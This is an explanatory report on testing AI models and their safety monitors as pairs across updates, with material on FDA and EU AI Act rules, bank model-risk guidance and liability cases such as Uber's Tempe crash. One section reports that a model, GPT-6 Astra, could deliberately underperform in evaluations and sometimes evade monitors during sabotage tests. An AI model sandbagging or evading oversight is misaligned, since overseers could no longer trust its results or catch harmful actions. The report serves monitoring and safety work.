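The extra training made the controller safer at every level of traffic, but the car with its monitor crashed more often. With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone would have crashed 26% less often than C2, yet with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. C5 had learned to avoid many of the hazards the monitor could handle, and more of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor worked as well with C5 as with C2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, but the actual figure was 0.174.

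The results also show that a team should compare an update with the version in service, which may not be the version just before it. C3 and C4 were worse than C2, so a team that rejected both would still have had C2 in service when it tested C5. With the monitor, C5 was safer than C4 at every level of traffic, so a team that compared each version only with the one before it would have accepted C5.

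Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not an estimate of how often it does. Even their best controller crashed about once every 3 km without the monitor. They give no margins of error, and the 4% difference in the lightest traffic could easily be chance, although all four differences are in the same direction. The monitor also raised false alerts on 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's steps, or about two to six a minute at ten steps a second. A real car that braked that often would cause accidents. A controller could make this worse by learning bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that trigger emergency braking.

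### The same effect in the X-ray service

Suppose the provider of the X-ray model releases a new version that misses 1.1 urgent images a day instead of 2. The hospital group keeps its monitor and the loose threshold.

| Per day | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent images labelled routine | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Of these, flagged by the monitor | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Missed by both | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 9% |

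The new version recognises nearly all the urgent images that the monitor used to catch. But it still misses the 0.8 a day that the monitor didn't catch, plus 0.2 a day that the old version labelled correctly. The provider could truthfully advertise 45% fewer misses, even though 25% more urgent patients would wait in the ordinary queue with no alarm.

If the old model makes e₁ dangerous errors a day and the monitor catches a share c₁ of them, and e₂ and c₂ are the figures for the new model, the new pair is safer only if

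e₂(1 − c₂) < e₁(1 − c₁)

Here the monitor would have to catch more than 27% of the new model's misses, but it catches 9%. If the group had assumed the catch rate was still 60%, it would have expected only 0.44 missed patients a day.

The monitor has also become an inefficient way to find missed urgent images. If the new model wrongly labels as many routine images urgent as before, the monitor still raises about 44 false alarms a day. Radiologists would open about 440 flagged images for each missed urgent one they found. If they opened the same number of images at random, they would find more than half as many missed urgent ones.

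The group can keep using the old version while it builds a monitor for the new version's errors. Running the new version on a year of stored images would give the group about 400 misses to work with. It could also use the old version as a monitor and flag any image that the old version calls urgent and the new one calls routine. That would catch the 0.2 urgent images a day that only the new version misses, but it would also bring back some of the old version's needless urgent calls.

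### Monitors tied to one version

Some monitors stop working as soon as the model changes. A probe's weights are fitted to one version's activations, and retraining the model can change what each activation represents. Suppose a probe multiplies two activations by 4 and −4, then applies the sigmoid function σ to their sum. A harmful prompt that produces activations of 1 and 0 gets a score of σ(4), or 0.98. If retraining swaps the roles of the two activations, the same prompt produces 0 and 1, and its score falls to 0.02. The software reports no error because 0.02 is a valid score.

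Real retraining changes thousands of activations in a less orderly way, and a light adjustment may leave a probe almost intact. Box monitors have the same weakness, because each box records the range of particular neurons. Deployers should assume that any such monitor needs retraining after the model's weights change, until a test shows otherwise. They should also test any threshold on the model's own confidence score after such a change.

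A monitor with its own sensor or copy of the image does not break in this way, but its catch rate can still fall. This happened to the laser-based monitor in the simulated car, which was independent of the network.

#### Changes without notice and retired versions

A deployer can retest after an update only if it knows the update happened. Replaying stored X-rays can reveal a change in an image model, but a language model's answers vary even without an update, so the deployer has to compare totals. It could send the same 400 prompts every week and count the refusals. If it normally counts about 20, chance alone should rarely take the count below 11 or above 29.

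Language model providers often offer a fixed, dated version of a model as well as a general name that always points to the newest one. A deployer with a monitor should request the dated version and log that version with every answer. This may not be enough, because the provider can change its filters or other software around the model without changing the weights.

Providers also retire old versions, which sets a deadline for testing and eventually makes it impossible to go back. Better models make this deadline harder to meet because misses are rarer and take longer to collect. The hospital group's first shadow run needed about 65 misses, which took 33 days at 2 a day. At 1.1 a day, the same number takes 59 days. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before switching off the old version, the group would have one day left to act on the result. The contract should keep the old version available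 for the full test and for a period after the new one is released.

### The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

An update can also weaken monitors that read a language model's written reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported lower monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

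The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". The cause is less clear, but Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues objected that the first press report on this design had caused undue alarm, and they said OpenAI had limited the design's use.

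OpenAI got these findings largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that do not depend on the written reasoning.

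This resembles the new X-ray model, which makes fewer errors, but ones that are harder to catch. Suppose harmful actions really did fall by half, and the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's. It would need to catch at least 60% of Astra's for the pair to be as safe as before. A drop in flags isn't enough to show that the pair is as safe, because flags also drop when a monitor misses more. A deployer that moves an agent from Sol to Astra should therefore measure its monitor's catch rate again.

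### An update procedure

The hospital group can handle an ordinary update in five steps:

1. Impact analysis: list everything that has changed and every part of the monitor that depends on it.
2. Regression set: run the old and new pairs on the same stored images and examine every urgent image that only the old pair catches.
3. Paired shadow run: run both pairs on live images, with only the old pair affecting the worklist.
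4. Release criterion: accept the new pair only if it meets limits that the group wrote down before the test.
5. Rollback: keep the old pair ready to use, and decide in advance what would make the group return to it.

The impact analysis determines how much of the remaining work is necessary. If the provider has only changed the colour of a button, a short replay should be enough. If the new version accepts children's X-rays, the group has to decide whether to keep its rule that sends them straight to a radiologist. The analysis should also cover changes on the hospital's side, because retuning the monitor creates a new model-monitor pair even if the model stays the same.

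A regression set for the X-ray service could contain a month of urgent images, about 600, and a larger sample of routine ones. It needs awkward cases and enough examples of each serious condition. The group should not give these images to the provider, because a new version trained on them would do well on the set without necessarily doing better on new patients. It helps to add recent cases but keep most of the set fixed, so that results from different years are comparable.

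#### Why to run the pairs side by side

Comparing the two pairs on the same images takes much less time than comparing them in separate periods. In the example, the old pair leaves 0.8 urgent patients a day without an alarm and the new pair leaves 1.0. If the group ran one pair after the other, it would need about four months of each to distinguish the difference from ordinary variation.

When both pairs run on the same images, the 0.8 cases a day that both miss cancel out, and only the 0.2 a day that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. After 25 days there would be about five such cases, all caught by the old pair and missed by the new one. If the pairs were equally good, all five would favour the old pair only about 3% of the time. The comparison takes longer when each pair catches cases that the other misses. If the new pair missed 0.5 cases a day that the old one caught,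 and caught 0.3 a day that the old one missed, the group would need about 54 days.

This method also saves reading time. Radiologists already promptly open every image that the old pair labels urgent or flags, so to complete the comparison they only need to read the extra images that the new pair would have sent them. The comparison shows which pair is better, but not how many urgent cases both miss. The group still needs its random audit for that.

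#### Criteria and rollback

For the X-ray service, the release criterion could be that the new pair leaves no more urgent patients without an alarm than the old one, raises no more than 50 alarms a day and does no worse on any serious condition. Exact equality is hard to prove with small samples, so testers often allow a small margin. These margins can add up: if each update may leave 0.1 more patients a day without an alarm than the version before, ten updates could raise the number from 0.8 to 1.8. The group should therefore compare every update with the original baseline as well as with the pair in service.

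A rollback has to restore both the old model and the old monitor. If the group has retuned the monitor for the new model and then reinstalls only the old model, it will be using a combination that nobody has tested. The group should practise the rollback during the limited release, when only one hospital depends on the new pair. After a real rollback, the old pair should reprocess the images still waiting in the queue, because the faulty version may have wrongly labelled some of them routine.

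### A patch that cannot wait

Sometimes the old version is too dangerous to keep for another month. Suppose attackers can take over the X-ray server by sending it a specially made image file, and the provider has released a fix. The duty manager could switch off the labels and call in extra readers for a few hours, but doing this for a month would leave each day's 20 urgent patients in the ordinary queue.

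A repair of this kind should not change any labels, and the group can check that in an afternoon by running the repaired model on stored urgent images. If 600 of these images get the same labels as before, then by the rule of three, the repair has probably changed fewer than 0.5% of such labels. That would mean at most 0.1 extra misses a day. A replay of 600 ordinary images would be a poor test for misses because only about 12 would be urgent. The group should also confirm that the monitor's scores have not changed and that a test alarm still reaches a radiologist. If the label on any urgent image changes, the group should treat the repaired model as a new one.

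The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers similar cases, in which an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then give more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The X-ray group could double its daily audit and review the control charts every few hours. It should also give the temporary approval an end date, by which someone has to finish the normal procedure or remove the patch, because the exception may otherwise become permanent.

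### Approval in advance: the FDA's change control plans

An update that a hospital has tested may still need a regulator's approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a further submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a medical device after its release, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This is slow for a model that the manufacturer wants to retrain regularly, so a 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

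The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against limits fixed in advance and release it.
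- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance explains these parts in detail. The changes should be few and specific, and the device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer should state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA suggests that manufacturers address, among other things, how they will check a device's alarms after an update, whether users can decline the update, and whether there are criteria for rolling it back. A manufacturer probably needs a new submission if it makes a significant change that the plan does not cover or departs from its protocol.

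One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor used in intensive care. The software reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the claim needs a new submission.

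The comparison with the original device keeps small losses from building up over many updates. But the plan protects the model and monitor as a pair only if the manufacturer supplies both. If a hospital has added its own monitor, the manufacturer can meet every limit in its plan and still release a version of the model that the monitor hardly works with.

At least one manufacturer has updated a product in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity when tested on patients who were not in the training data. Its developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

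Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models, and many of these devices came out before the FDA had finished its guidance.

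Buyers may also struggle to learn what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and a user notification procedure for 74%. Of the plans with a notification procedure, 70% notified users through changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 30% did so through direct correspondence. A hospital that doesn't regularly reread the instructions could miss an update that alters its monitor's catch rate, so it needs a notice clause in its contract even if the FDA has approved the plan.

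### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined and documented during the first assessment are exempt. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. Substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, which apply to the same products.

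In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The rule matters to deployers because Article 25 can make an organisation the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the organisation puts its own name or trademark on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that instructs a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would probably become a provider in the third way, and so take on the provider's much heavier legal duties. According to the article, substantial modification is generally not possible with off-the-shelf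 tools that have one specific function, presumably because the buyer can't change much in them.

The timetable depends on the type of system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices, which would include the X-ray model. According to HumanXAI (2026), systems already on the market by then remain outside these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, although the wording of Article 111 is "significant changes in their designs". Some providers might put off safety improvements because an update could bring an older product under the Act.

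#### Does adding a monitor count?

None of these rules directly covers whether adding a monitor is a substantial modification. That probably depends on what the monitor does and who describes it in the technical documents.

A monitor that only alerts a radiologist is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, because it leaves the model's labels and purpose unchanged. A monitor that changes labels or reorders the worklist alters what the combined system does. It could count if the provider did not plan for it and it affects something the assessment covered, such as accuracy or human oversight. The clearest case would be a monitor that let the hospital use the model on children when the provider had intended it only for adults, because this would change the model's intended purpose.

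A learned monitor may also be a high-risk AI system itself. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an AI system is a "safety component" if its purpose is to fulfil a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An X-ray monitor seems to meet at least the first criterion. A hospital that builds one could therefore be the provider of the monitor while remaining only the deployer of the model. The Commission's guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The guidelines are still a draft, and they cover how to classify high-risk systems but don't address whether a change is substantial. Simple rules have another advantage here, since a rule based on age is probably not an AI system under the Act.

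The hospital group can reduce the uncertainty by asking the provider, before installation, to confirm in writing whether the monitor fits within the assessed design. Better still, the provider could include an interface for external monitors among its planned changes. If the provider refuses, the group can start with a monitor that only alerts staff, and get legal advice before letting it reorder the queue. It would be bad if a deployer left out a useful monitor only because it feared becoming a provider.

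### What replaced SR 11-7 in US banking

Banks have had formal rules for changing models for longer than most industries. The main US text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. One of those two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026). Policies and vendor documents that still cite SR 11-7 are out of date.

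The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks should check riskier models more thoroughly and decide how often to validate each model based on how often it changes. When a model's performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it.

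The guidance's definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes fixed rules. If a bank adds a learned monitor to a fraud detection model, the monitor is probably a second model and needs its own validation. A rule that stops every payment above a certain amount is not a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a language model that checks payments or any agent that it supervises. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on these systems.

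SR 26-2 advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including how models interact and whether they rely on the same data or assumptions. It does not mention testing a model and its monitor as a pair, but this advice gives banks a good reason to do so. A bank that validated a new fraud model and its old monitor separately could pass both and still let more fraud through.

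The guidance applies the same principles to purchased models, even when the vendor withholds the code and data. A bank can still compare the product's results with what happened. For a fraud model, it can run the old and new pairs of model and monitor on the same past payments and count the fraudulent ones each pair would have let through.

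## Deciding who answers when the system fails

Several organisations can contribute to one failure. Suppose the invented X-ray monitor flags an urgent image, nobody opens it for three hours, and the patient's collapsed lung gets worse. The provider's model gave the wrong label. The monitor's supplier built a detector that raises many false alarms, the hospital group chose the threshold, and a radiologist left the alarm unanswered. Asking who was "responsible" mixes three questions:

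- **Who must act?** Someone has to open the image, suspend the model or install a fix, and needs to know this before anything goes wrong.
- **Who must explain?** Someone has to produce the records and account for what happened to the patient, a regulator or a court.
- **Who pays, or faces punishment?** This covers compensation, fines, the loss of a licence and prosecution.

When a system fails, the person who had to act, the person who can explain the failure, the party who pays and the person at fault can all be different. If a model wrongly labels a medical image routine, the duty radiologist had to act on the image but can't explain the label, and the hospital's insurer may pay without having done anything wrong. Problems arise when an organisation assumes that whoever holds one of these responsibilities also holds the others. If a hospital makes a clinician responsible for alarms and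 then treats that assignment as proof of fault, sensible clinicians will refuse the role.

### Dividing the work before a failure

The hospital group can decide before installation who must act and, in part, who must explain. The table is a proposal for the X-ray service, not a statement of the law.

| | Installation | Alarms | Updates | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Disclose the model's known weaknesses; supply a test copy | Supply scores and logs in an agreed form | Give notice; keep the old version available | Investigate the model; report to the regulator; warn other customers |
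| Deployer | Analyse hazards; choose the threshold; train staff | Provide enough staff to answer alarms in time; track response times | Test the model and monitor as a pair | Protect patients; suspend the model if necessary; preserve records; inform the patient |
| Monitor supplier | State the catch rate and false-alarm rate, and the model version they apply to | Make sure alarms arrive; report any failure of the detector | Retest the monitor when it or the model changes | Investigate a missed case or a lost alarm |
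| Operator | Object if the training or time is too short | Open flagged cases and record a decision | Report odd results after a change | Write down what happened; alert the duty manager |

The provider and the monitor supplier often have no contract with each other, so notice of a model update may reach only the hospital, which then has to pass it on to the supplier. If the hospital builds the monitor itself, it also takes on the supplier's duties.

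The operator can meet these duties only if the deployer has met its own. For example, a radiologist can't open 45 flagged images a day if the deployer's rota leaves time for only 20.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers the first two questions in some detail for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it in use, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system may put people at risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the national authority that enforces the Act. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

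The word "authority" should rule out an overseer who can't override a label. "Support" arguably rules out leaving one radiologist with more alarms than anyone could open, but the Act doesn't set a maximum number of alarms.

Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for systematically collecting and analysing data on the product's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems. That could include a hospital's learned monitor, but only if the hospital tells the provider about it.

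Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

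The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so even a prompt repair could break the rule.

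Deployers who identify a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider's 15 days to report can start when the deployer finds out, so a hospital that discusses the case internally for two weeks may leave the provider only one day.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already require manufacturers to report injuries, with similar deadlines. If a collapsed lung were caught late, the manufacturer would normally report it under the device rules. If the system consistently missed urgent cases in one ethnic group, the provider might have to report under Article 73 too. Near misses fall outside the definition, so the hospital needs its own log for them.

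Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed key obligations under the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of these systems. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they should start to matter on the same dates as Article 26.

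A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to the injured patient, who has to claim compensation under other laws.

### What the UK's National Commission recommends

In the United Kingdom, official work on the same questions is at an earlier stage. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The agreement between patients, clinicians and industry is notable, even though people who answer such a call tend to have complaints. The commission's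 *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners also called unclear liability a significant blocker to adoption.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They are proposals, and Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* points out that they change no law by themselves. Several concern who acts, explains or pays:

- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should allocate responsibilities, including who supplies each risk control (recommendation 28).
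- Manufacturers and users should have clear and, where appropriate, standard ways to report and share information about performance and safety (recommendation 18).
- The health department should bring organisations together to make sure that patients can get redress after substandard care.
- Regulators should be able to fine manufacturers that break the law.
- The public should be able to look up adverse incidents involving a particular device.

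According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission made the contract proposal to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, which staff and patients use to report problems with medicines and devices. Many clinicians who answered the call for evidence did not know that the scheme already covers AI devices.

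The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). But Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law has not changed yet. A working group will clarify who is responsible for what, and a detailed plan is due by spring 2027. On fines, the government has agreed only that the MHRA should explore further enforcement powers, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

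Until then, existing law decides who pays. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a non-binding statement on English law, which Mondaq summarises in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*. In the taskforce's view, contracts will usually decide how companies in a supply chain share liability. Without a contract, a claimant will normally have to prove negligence. An employer can be liable for an employee who wrongfully uses AI, and a professional can be negligent for using AI badly or for failing to use it.

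Strict liability means an injured person doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. The taskforce believes English law applies it to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The invented X-ray model is software, so a patient in England would probably have to prove that someone was negligent. In Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*, the vice president of the Law Society says stand-alone software and harm without evidence of negligence are unresolved problems. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors, is disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law.

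### Duties in the United States

American hospitals and manufacturers already have separate reporting duties, with deadlines, under the FDA's device rules:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
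| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |

Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. This helps separate the duty to explain from the question of who pays, and other organisations could adopt the same rule in their own procedures.

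Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. If the X-ray monitor silently stopped for a weekend and every patient recovered, the manufacturer might have to report it, but only if someone told them. Unlike Article 26, these rules don't require a hospital to name a trained person to oversee an AI device. American hospitals largely decide who oversees these devices through their own policies, knowing they could be sued for negligence.

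### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

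| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg while the car travels at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software classifies her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

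The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because its system raised false alarms, and braking suddenly for each one would have been dangerous. During the delay, the software checked the hazard while the person at the wheel was supposed to respond. But the car gave her no warning until the delay ended. By then braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation Uber had programmed the car only to sound an alert and slow gently.

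The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the braking systems were not designed to work together. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run at once, and removed the delay.

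Vasquez had looked down for most of the last six seconds. A television programme was streaming on her phone, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. The NTSB found that Uber's managers rarely reviewed the camera recordings, which could have shown them whether drivers were watching the road.

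The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The three questions had different answers in this case. Vasquez had to act, and Uber had to explain what happened because no one else had most of the data. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

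### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the fault for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while bending down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

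Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for inadequate warnings and misleading marketing (Landes, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*). It awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026).

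Tesla's compensatory damages are its one-third share of losses of about $130 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up 82% of its bill. A company with a third of the fault can therefore owe far more than a third of the victims' losses.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court bases that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla.

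In another supporting brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any product liability duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to its case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, carmakers will face less legal risk for leaving out a stronger driver-attention monitor that competitors also lack. If it rejects the argument, a carmaker that knows of such a monitor may need a good reason for omitting it. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, so the division of fault is not settled law.

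The Tempe case ended differently partly because a criminal court decides whether one defendant is guilty of a particular crime, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentages. The cases therefore don't show that the law has become more lenient toward operators, and the Florida jury still put two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

### Whether operators absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

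She argues that automation spreads control over an outcome among engineers, managers and software, but courts and the press still look for a person close to the event. In her account, the operator is easy to find and visibly did something wrong. Automation also leaves the operator to handle the hardest moments with less practice, so a visible mistake is likely.

Elish draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light there led operators to believe a valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were unprepared to take over.

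The Tempe crash fits Elish's description well, since the only person convicted was Vasquez, whom Uber had left alone in a car that gave no useful warning. But Elish works from selected cases, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Vasquez's control was also limited rather than absent, and she might have prevented the death by watching the road, which was her job.

Those who favor making a named person responsible reply that someone must still have the authority to stop the system. If everyone shares a duty, each person may assume that someone else will act. According to Patient Safety Learning, respondents to the UK Commission's call for evidence wanted to spread accountability, but healthcare professionals also stressed that clinical accountability should remain. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) likewise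 supports both shared responsibility and "clear lines of accountability".

This reply is persuasive about who must act but barely addresses who should be held responsible for a failure. A hospital can name the duty manager who may suspend the X-ray model without holding that person responsible for a threshold somebody else chose. Naming someone is fair only if that person also has the information, time and power to use the authority.

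#### Shared and strict liability

Supporters of shared liability want to divide the cost according to how much control each party has over the risk. Medical Protection agrees with the UK Commission that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink", and argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to control or reduce a risk. Dividing the cost this way gives each organisation a reason to fix its own part of the system. But working out the shares takes expert evidence and years of litigation. Where each defendant owes only its own share, victims also lose out if a defendant can't pay.

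Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the cost falls on a company that can insure against it and change the design. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, to presume that its product was defective.

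The main objection to strict liability is that a provider may have to pay for harm caused by conditions it doesn't control, such as an overloaded reading room. The provider could respond by raising prices or refusing to let hospitals attach their own monitors. The claimant also still has to show a defect and a link between it and the injury.

### An alarm ignored after many false ones

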